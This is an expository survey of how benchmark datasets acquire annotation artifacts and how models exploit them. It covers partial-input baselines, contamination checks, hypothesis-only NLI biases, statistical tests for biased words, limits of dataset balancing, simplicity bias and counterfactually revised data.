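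They trained RoBERTa separately for each way of removing part of the input. They also paid online participants a bonus for each correct answer. Accuracies are in percent, and a random guess gets 25:

| Input | Who answered | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | RoBERTa | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Everything | people | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Question and options | RoBERTa | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| Question and options | people | 39.3 | 31.9 |
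| Passage and options | RoBERTa | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| Options only | RoBERTa | 40.0 | 34.7 |

Berzak and colleagues write that machines can correctly guess the answers to 47 percent of the RACE questions without the passage. Some of those correct answers are luck, since a model that could answer 29 percent of the questions and picked at random from the four options on the rest would get about the same score.

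People could guess some of the answers too. RoBERTa and the participants guessed correctly on the same 18 percent of RACE questions and the same 12 percent of OneStopQA questions. Multiplying their separate success rates gives 18.5 and 11.9 percent, so the overlap is about what one would expect if their successes were unrelated. Berzak and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa uses statistical regularities that people would struggle to spot. If so, a dataset builder can't rule out such regularities by asking people to guess.

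Answers are harder to guess on OneStopQA than on RACE when the passage is missing, but easier when only the question is missing. OneStopQA's correct answers always follow from the passage, which helps a model that has the passage and the options. On RACE, RoBERTa beats chance by 22 points without the passage and by 15 points with only the options, so most of the clues are in the options.

### Artifact, knowledge or a memorised item

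The models that Kaushik and Lipton tested learned the task from each benchmark's own training examples. A large language model is trained on much of the web but often not on the benchmark's training examples, which makes its partial-input score harder to interpret. If it picks the right option without being given the question, it may have used an artifact, such as one option being longer or more carefully worded than the others. It may instead have learned enough about the subject to rule out the other options as false. Or its training data may have included the test item and its answer, which researchers call contamination.

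Several controls help separate these explanations. Researchers can test for an artifact by editing the suspected cue while keeping the knowledge the question requires. They can test for knowledge by asking the question without the options and checking whether the model produces the answer. The cleanest control for contamination is to use items published after the model's training cutoff. Another is to hide a wrong option and ask the model to reproduce it. Knowing the subject doesn't reveal which wrong answers an examiner invented, so a close match suggests that the model has seen the item.

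### Answering from the options alone

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone and tested it on held-out questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 39 percent, where chance is 25 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options instead of four, it scored 41 percent, where chance is 10 percent.

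The difference probably comes from the extra options, because another language model wrote them. If Qwen3-4B could recognise and discard all six, it would be left with four options and an accuracy of roughly 39 percent. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the numbers fit it. Without the additional training, the same model got only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when they prompted it with the options. It already had its knowledge and any memorised items before that training, so much of the gain to 41 percent probably comes from regularities in the options, although training may also have taught it to use its knowledge better.

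A low score from prompting a model with only the answer options is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, filtered to reduce its known flaws. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better, scoring 93 percent compared with 87 percent.

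Success without the question can also involve real reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The paper also examines the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. These models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as picking the odd one out, but they also recalled facts, eliminated false statements and tried to reconstruct the question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its reconstruction matched the meaning of the original 83 percent of the time if it answered correctly and 9 percent of the time if it answered incorrectly.

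One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct but does belong in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle. Its earlier correct answer therefore came from an artifact.

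In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison of questions. They count an item as having a shortcut if language models can answer it from the options but can't infer the original question. This check reduced the share of suspect items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 83 to 6 percent. However, a model that had memorised an item could also reconstruct its question, so a correct reconstruction is evidence against a shallow cue but doesn't distinguish knowledge from contamination.

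*BenchMarker* therefore includes a web search for each item. Ten models averaged 85 percent on the MMLU items the search found online and 75 percent on the rest. Memorisation could explain the gap, but widely copied questions may also be easier, and on several other benchmarks models scored slightly lower on the items found online. The search agreed with human checkers on 71 percent of items and missed many that the checkers found online.

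Ovcharov (2026) ran the most thorough set of controls in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and discarded the questions it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4 percent without the question, which is below chance. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 percent, so filtering with one model had evidently left cues that a stronger model could use.

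A preference for certain answer positions can also produce an above-chance score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent only because it answered "A" 92 percent of the time and "A" was correct slightly more often than the other letters. To rule out this effect, Ovcharov placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content and picks position j with probability qⱼ, its accuracy is qⱼ when the correct answer is there. The four probabilities add up to 1, so its average accuracy is 25 percent whatever its preference. GPT-5.6 averaged 50 percent on this test.

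GPT-5.6 probably used legal knowledge. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which doesn't match the wording of the civil code. Simple rules, such as choosing the longest option, scored at most 30 percent.

Contamination remains possible, since the exam and its answers had been public since July 2024. To test for it, Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked the models to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 49.3 percent without the questions, reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6 percent of cases, so it had probably seen some of the items. But it was no better at answering those items from the options alone, although the data are consistent with anything from 20 points worse to 14 points better. Ovcharov didn't report this test for GPT-5.6. He also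 used GPT-4o as a control, because its training data reportedly end before the exam was published. It gained almost nothing from the options, but it is also weaker than the models that did, so the comparison can't settle whether contamination explains their gains.

Such knowledge can help only if the options themselves contain claims. In LEXam, a benchmark of law exams, the four-option questions have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Models given only these options scored at chance.

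### Vision-language models without the image

Researchers can test vision-language models on questions about pictures without showing them the pictures. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five models given only the text of MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions with images, were right 51.2 percent of the time. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that language models with no visual training correctly answered about 39 to 45 percent of the questions on video benchmarks. Some of this accuracy comes from knowledge, because a question that shows a famous building may already give away the answer in its text. But Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MMMU-Pro with neither the image nor the question, and it chose the right one of ten options 51 percent of the time, so regularities in the options must account for part of the accuracy without images.

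The wording of the prompt affects these scores. Asadi and colleagues (2026) report in *MIRAGE* that models often describe an image in detail when there is none, and that their own model ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without any X-rays. Accuracy dropped markedly when the prompt told models that the image was missing and asked them to guess. In the video experiments, some models refused to answer without the video until small changes to the prompt made them answer. A researcher who tried only one prompt could therefore badly underestimate how well models can answer from the text alone.

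Removing the image can also disrupt the model, as Elazar and colleagues warned about deleting a premise. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA, a vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model it is built on, and LLaVA did consistently worse on text questions that need no image. LLaVA's score without an image can therefore underestimate how much one can infer from the text, so a separate language model makes a better baseline.

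Some visual questions do pass the test. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models correctly answered 40 to 69 percent of one set with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference measures what the image contributed. The low score without the image shows that knowledge or memorised text could have helped little on its own, though a model might still combine a trivial visual cue with the question, as in the code-word dataset.

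A benchmark that needs no images is a poor test, but similar training data may also produce models that make little use of images. Under log loss, the best possible model without the image has a higher average loss than the best model with it. The difference is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known:

loss without image − loss with image = H(y|q) − H(y|q, v) = I(y; v|q)

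Here q is the question, v the image and y the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that when this difference is small, a model can ignore the image and still have a nearly minimal loss, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. As evidence, it reports that at least one of five models answered 46.1 percent of its questions correctly without the image. That figure is higher than any single model's score would be, because each question gets five attempts. It also comes from test questions, while the argument is about training data. However, *Watch Before You Answer* found that training data for video models also contains many questions answerable from text alone. Across the ten domains that the first paper tested, seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points.

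## How labelled datasets acquire artifacts and why networks use them

A high partial-input score indicates that a dataset contains predictive patterns, but not what they are or where they came from. In inference data, researchers have traced many of these patterns to the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0 percent of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0 percent with a neural network that reads the hypothesis as a sequence. The network did only two percentage points better than fastText, so most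 of the clues to the label are probably in single words and short phrases.

Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets, whose builders had obtained the hypotheses in different ways. The accuracies are in percent, on the validation set for MNLI and on the test set for the others:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
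| MNLI | crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | science questions and their answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SICK | rule-based rewriting | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | simplified image captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SPR | templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | premise with words replaced | 61.1 | 57.5 |
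| DPR | premise with its pronoun replaced | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The model gained 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote from scratch. It also gained 21 points on SPR, whose hypotheses a program generated from templates, and beat the best published result on that dataset, 80.6 percent. SPR asks whether a participant in an event has some property, such as being sentient, and the model learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this pattern from a writing habit because it reflects a regularity of the real world. But a high score on SPR doesn't show that a model used the premise.

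In FN+, bad grammar was a clue that a hypothesis did not follow from its premise. The dataset's builders made such hypotheses by replacing a word with one that crowd workers had rejected as a paraphrase, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Among those that did not follow from the premise, 80 percent of those the model labelled correctly were ungrammatical, compared with 62 percent of those it mislabelled as entailments.

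### What the crowd workers did

Before they started, SNLI's crowd workers saw an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors," the neutral one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch." In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailment, and phrases that give a purpose, like "to catch a stick", became typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. They had no comparison group that received different instructions, so some of these patterns might have appeared anyway.

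A quick way to write an entailed hypothesis is to make the premise vaguer. Workers replaced "guitar" with "instrument" and exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and left out a person's gender. Others deleted words from the premise. As a result, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses. For a neutral hypothesis, workers added a detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, such as a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". These additions made neutral hypotheses longer, with a median length of 9 words, whereas 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer.

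The premises are captions of photographs, mostly of people doing things, so a hypothesis that the people are sleeping contradicts nearly all of them. Of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list as most typical of contradiction, three refer to sleeping and four indicate that something or someone is absent ("nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty"). "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, always in a contradiction. "Cat" is also on the list, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

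To reach 67 percent accuracy, fastText must have combined many weak clues, because each of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradiction occurs in at most 3.2 percent of the contradictions.

They also divided the test set into examples that fastText had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"), and tested three models that received both sentences. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues infer that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only fastText's clues would get every hard example wrong, so DIIN must also have learned a good deal from the premises. Some of the hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

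Hypotheses written by a language model can contain the same clues as those written by these crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* tested a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI. It was right on 72 percent of SNLI's test data and 88 percent of hypotheses written by GPT-4, so the clues were even more reliable in GPT-4's writing.

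Asking people to write harder examples weakens the clues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), crowd workers wrote hypotheses over three rounds to try to fool a trained model. RoBERTa trained on the hypotheses alone scored 51.0, 42.6 and 41.5 percent on the three rounds, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. With the premises included, it scored 71.3, 43.3 and 43.0 percent. In the last two rounds, the premises added almost nothing because RoBERTa failed at the task, not because the hypotheses gave the labels away.

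### A statistical test for single words

"Sleeping" seems to be an obvious artifact, but the case is less clear for "amazing" in a film review, which usually comes with praise. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict rule that no single word should give any information about the label in data meant to test language understanding. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative or sarcastic review and would not decide on that word alone. The paper defines a competency problem as one where all labels are equally likely given any single feature, though the features it uses are mostly words.

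To model how people's biases affect a dataset, Gardner and colleagues use rejection sampling. Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and a person draws examples from an ideal source in which "amazing" occurs equally often with both. Whenever it occurs with the negative label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws another. For every 100 positive examples with the word, 100 × (1 − r) negative ones remain, so the share of positives among them is

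1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 the share is one half, with r = 0.5 it is two thirds, and with r = 1 the word never occurs in a negative example. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar when people write examples, not that people write them this way. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples by the same method does not change the bias.

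They then test whether a word's distribution over the labels could be due to chance. If a word occurs n times, a share p of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, the test statistic is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

If a word occurs in 400 examples of a dataset with three labels, and 40 percent of these examples have the same label, the share exceeds the expected one third by 0.067. The standard error is 0.024, so z is 2.8. If the word occurs in only 100 examples, with the same 40 percent share, z is 1.4. A one-sided test at the 1 percent level requires a z of at least 2.33, so the 40 percent share counts as an artifact in the larger sample but not in the smaller one.

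SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, so at the 1 percent significance level hundreds would pass the test by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the significance level by 28,000, which raises the required z to about 5. A word with 40 percent of its occurrences in one class then needs about 1,230 occurrences to pass, while a word that always occurs with the same label needs only about 13.

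Earlier searches for artifacts, including that of Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by how strongly they favour a label and used an arbitrary cutoff to exclude rare words. The z-test accounts for word frequency and finds many more artifacts in SNLI. The words with the highest z are "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment. Each favours its label only slightly, but is so common that chance is very unlikely to explain the preference.

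Under this test, larger datasets contain more detectable artifacts because, for a fixed share p, z grows with the square root of n. A dataset four times as large doubles the z of every biased word, so some slightly biased words cross the threshold. When Gardner and colleagues kept a random 24 percent of the SNLI training data, which should roughly halve each z, far fewer words crossed the threshold because the smaller sample provided less evidence of bias, even though the words were as biased as before.

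To test whether such mild correlations affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label more probability after the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. A model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth of SNLI's data, showed a difference of only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset, but the two models also had different architectures. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

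A more natural test is to edit a real text and see if the prediction changes. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on 100 reviews that included the writer's rating, such as "6/10". Deleting the rating changed 9 percent of the predictions, but inverting it, so that 1 became 9, changed 34 percent. Most of the reviews evidently contained enough other evidence for BERT to make the same prediction without the rating, but in about a third of them an inverted rating outweighed that evidence.

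Pezeshkpour and colleagues call a feature an artifact if it correlates with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal sample of the task. A reviewer's rating fits this definition awkwardly, since it would agree with the reviewer's opinion in almost any sample. They count it as an artifact because they assume the task is to infer the opinion from the prose.

### Correlation without relevance, and relevance without correlation

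Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations between words and labels alike. Suppose the reviewers in a restaurant dataset like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. We can easily imagine other reviewers who hate pizza, but not ones who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

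He illustrates this with a small grammar that builds sentences from a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. In the first version, the grammar tends to produce positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi. If 40 percent of the sentences are positive about pizza, 40 percent are negative about sushi, and the other two combinations make up 10 percent each, then 80 percent of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" therefore strongly predicts positive sentiment, although swapping the foods would never change a label.

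Conversely, a dataset can pass the test of Gardner and colleagues even when its labels depend on particular words. Suppose the grammar produces "was delicious", "was disappointing", "wasn't delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and the choice of food is independent of the sentiment. Each word then appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, but changing "was" to "wasn't" or "delicious" to "disappointing" always reverses the label.

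Natural text is almost never so evenly balanced. People would have to use negation in exactly half of their sentences, whether praising or complaining, and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label to some extent, even if annotators are unbiased. Deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task. Under the causal definition he favours, a correlation should be removed if the word predicts the label but could be changed without changing the label.

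This objection doesn't affect the z-test's use for finding correlations, but a word can exceed the threshold without indicating a fault in the dataset. "Cat" and "delicious" may both exceed it, but only "cat" does so because of how the data was collected.

### How far balancing can go

Since an artifact lies in a skewed distribution, dataset builders have tried to even it out by adding or removing examples. VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, adds to each question and picture in an earlier dataset a second picture for which the same question has a different answer.

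Removing examples is riskier. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. Deleting easy examples can also remove valid ones from which a model could learn, for instance, that dogs are animals. Careful selection can work better. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected for examples that were ambiguous to a model. Training on this subset had worked better than training on the full data, and the subset had far fewer biased words than a random sample of the same size.

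Hiring more annotators also helps to the extent that their biases differ and cancel out, but it doesn't reduce biases they share, such as those from a common set of instructions.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can never remove every spurious pattern. They give the example of a training set with two positive texts, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative texts, "very bad" and "not good". Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still learn all four labels by memorising pairs of words, and it will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

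Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn from this training set, because each text is a single pair and would have to occur with both labels. The same happens in any dataset once the balancing covers combinations as long as the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove all spurious correlations and still keep some useful information.

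Gardner and colleagues don't recommend the extreme case, since they want only single features to be uninformative and expect the meaning to be in the combinations. The argument shows that balanced words don't guarantee understanding, but balancing them may still be useful. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing some correlations can improve generalisation.

They also describe a cycle in which builders filter a dataset until current models do badly on it, larger models solve it within a year or two, and the next builders filter harder. With larger models, scores rose from 47 to 93 percent on HellaSwag and from 79 to 90 percent on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

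Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are worth learning. A person who hears that somebody got a present assumes the recipient was pleased, and is usually right. Texts leave out much of what readers need, so readers fall back on what is normally true. A model trained on perfectly balanced data could not do this. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would rather a model did not learn at all.

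Such assumptions can mislead when the text is ambiguous. Schwartz and Stanovsky tested a sentiment classifier on the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could express pleasure or disappointment. The model classified it as positive with 99.99 percent confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the three most influential words. They suggest letting models abstain or ask for more information in such cases. They also recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and learning from a few examples instead of a large training set, so that models are exposed to fewer annotation artifacts.

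### Why networks choose the simpler feature

Artifacts matter more because networks do not give equal weight to every feature that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can rely entirely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others. Researchers already knew of this preference for simple functions, called simplicity bias, and had mostly regarded it as a reason why networks generalise well.

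Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In their synthetic data, each example has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to classify every example correctly. On the first coordinate, all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, so the boundary needs only one piece. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

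To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among the test examples, which broke the connection between those coordinates and the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 had no effect, even though each of them predicted the label perfectly.

They got the same result with images. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. The networks used only the digits. A network that had learned both features would have been harder to fool, because one could offset an error in the other.

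The networks' preference for simple features could lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another version, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it could predict at most 95 percent of the labels, while the complex coordinates still predicted all of them. The networks continued to rely only on the simple one. Combining the outputs of several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which adds inputs slightly altered to cause errors.

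Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold for natural data, where one can't list the features or count the pieces of a boundary. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than modern language models. In SNLI, however, detecting "nobody" is clearly simpler than computing the intended mapping, because it takes one word of the hypothesis rather than a comparison of two sentences.

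The amount of training data can change which feature a network relies on. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule and the corrections needed wherever the rule leaves the labels uncertain. In an invented example, a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits of correction per example, while a complex rule takes 1,050 bits and leaves 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut gives the shorter description, at 350 bits against 1,150. With 10,000, the complex rule does, at 2,050 bits against 3,050. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the order this trade-off predicts.

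More data can therefore move a network away from a simple shortcut, although it also makes slight word biases easier to detect. It helps only if the shortcut fails on some training examples, because otherwise relying on the shortcut causes no training errors. Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can do harm when the complex feature is itself an unreliable environmental cue.

### Large networks and memorised exceptions

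Most artifacts have exceptions in the training data, but these do not always stop a network from using the artifact. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network with enough parameters can memorise the exceptions and keep using the artifact for everything else.

Consider 1,000 training examples with two features. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 900 of them, the majority, and disagrees in the other 100, the minority. The core feature is the one that the builders want the model to use. It is noisy and gives the correct label for 85 percent of the examples in both groups. A model could follow either feature:

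| | Follows the spurious feature | Follows the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the majority | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Errors in the minority | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Examples to memorise for a perfect training score | 100 | 150 |

A small model can't memorise the examples that its feature misclassifies, so it gets them wrong. If every example counts equally, the spurious feature gives fewer errors than the core feature, 10 percent against 15. Engineers can correct this by giving the minority group more weight, so that both groups count equally in training. The spurious feature then has a weighted error of 50 percent, while the core feature's stays at 15, so the small model learns to use the core feature.

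A large model can reach zero training error with either feature by memorising the exceptions. The extra weight then no longer matters, because there are no errors left to multiply. If training favours solutions with less memorising, as Sagawa and colleagues argue, the model will use the spurious feature and memorise 100 examples instead of 150. Memorising those examples doesn't help it classify new ones, so it will get new minority examples wrong.

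This pattern appeared on two image datasets when training gave extra weight to the minority groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, which far more women than men have. The smallest network had an error of 25.6 percent on its worst group. The largest networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group error was over 60 percent. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, while the models with zero training error had at least 42.4 percent. On both datasets, the larger models had better average accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement.

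In synthetic data, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the groups and the noise in the spurious feature. When the groups were equal in size, using a large model did no harm. This fits the example, where a model given 500 minority examples would have to memorise 500 exceptions if it used the spurious feature, but still only 150 if it used the core feature. Adding enough noise to the spurious feature also removed the harm, as expected, because a model that uses a noisier feature has more exceptions to memorise.

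Their account suggests discarding majority examples instead of giving the minority more weight. If only 100 of the 900 majority examples remain, following the spurious feature still means memorising 100 examples, but following the core feature means memorising only about 30. Sagawa and colleagues found that, for large models, discarding examples worked much better than reweighting them. A large model trained on less than 5 percent of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. This is a form of dataset balancing, and it requires knowing the spurious feature in advance and discarding most of the data.

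In Poliak and colleagues' count, examples containing the word "nobody" were always labelled contradiction. With a word like this, a network would have no exceptions to memorise and engineers would have none to weight more heavily, so somebody would have to write some.

### Sentence patterns in instruction-tuned models

Large language models learn from far more varied text than SNLI, but engineers often teach them to follow instructions using datasets that have a few standard phrasings for each task. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* whether models associate a subject area with the grammatical pattern of its instructions, which they describe as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model that had only learned to answer this pattern with a country might also reply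 "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence.

Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. For countries, one version was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The wording was deliberately vague so that it would not reveal the type of fact. They then trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples and tested whether the models could complete the facts.

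In the tests, a fact appeared either in its own pattern or in the pattern of another type, for example a country in the sentence for genres. Shaib and colleagues also varied the words. They substituted synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or they paraphrased the whole sentence, which changes the pattern. The results for the instruction-tuned versions are the share of correct completions, in percent, first in the fact's own pattern and then in another's:

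| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

When sentences kept the training wording but used the pattern of another type of fact, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Antonyms hardly reduced accuracy when the sentence used the fact's own pattern, even though they reversed its meaning. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

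The results with random words don't fit this explanation well. These sentences have the same sequence of parts of speech as the training sentences, so a model that relied on the sequence should still have done well in the fact's own pattern, but accuracy was at most 24 percent. Replacing key words with synonyms or antonyms leaves much of the original sentence in place, so the models may have recognised the remaining words instead of the grammar. The experiment is better evidence that the models tied their knowledge to a familiar phrasing than that they used its syntax. The link between phrasing and type of fact was also perfect by design, which makes it easier to learn than any in ordinary training data.

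Shaib and colleagues then tested for the effect in models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a widely used collection of instructions. They tried every available instruction template on each input, labelled the templates that a model answered correctly "in-domain" and the rest "cross-domain", and then reworded both. On a sentiment task, with synonyms in the instructions, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85 percent in-domain and 48 percent cross-domain. The figures were 69 and 36 percent for GPT-4o, and 100 and 44 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 percent on both. On an inference task based on SNLI, accuracy was lower cross-domain than in-domain by 15 points for OLMo-2-7B, 23 for GPT-4o, 31 for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for Llama-4-Maverick.

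Part of these gaps comes from how the test sorts its templates. A model has by definition failed with the cross-domain templates, so it will probably do worse on reworded versions of them too, whatever caused the failure. Some templates may just be confusing. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on FlanV2. One can connect the drop to the training data only for OLMo-2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

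## Counterfactually revised data: testing and reducing reliance on spurious patterns

A classifier trained on film reviews may learn to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, although both words describe genre, not opinion. A statistical test of whether a word predicts the label can't distinguish "horror" from "awful", because both do. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, distinguish them by causation. They call an association between a feature and a label spurious if it is due to confounding, such as a common cause of both, rather than a direct or indirect causal path.

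The definition leads to the test that Eisenstein later applied to "pizza" and "amazing". Changing only the genre would not change the label, so the association between "horror" and negative labels is spurious. The word may still predict negative labels because, for example, low-budget films are often horror and often disappoint reviewers.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had no software that could change only the opinion in a text, so they paid people to do it.

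### The editing task

Two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were assigned to each of 2,500 reviews from the film website IMDb, half of them positive. The workers had to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Because of the last rule, a negative review of a horror film becomes a positive review that still contains "horror". The word therefore occurs equally often with both labels in the originals and revisions together.

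The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2 percent and kept one for each review. This left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, 1,707 of them for training. One worker changed a rating from 3 to 8 stars out of 10, treating the rating as part of what makes a review positive, whereas Pezeshkpour and colleagues had counted ratings as artifacts. Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to turn praise into sarcasm.

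Two workers who revised the same review often changed different words. On average, both had edited only 25.5 percent of the positions that at least one of them had edited, and 16.2 percent in the longest reviews. A review can therefore become positive in several ways, and the dataset records one of them.

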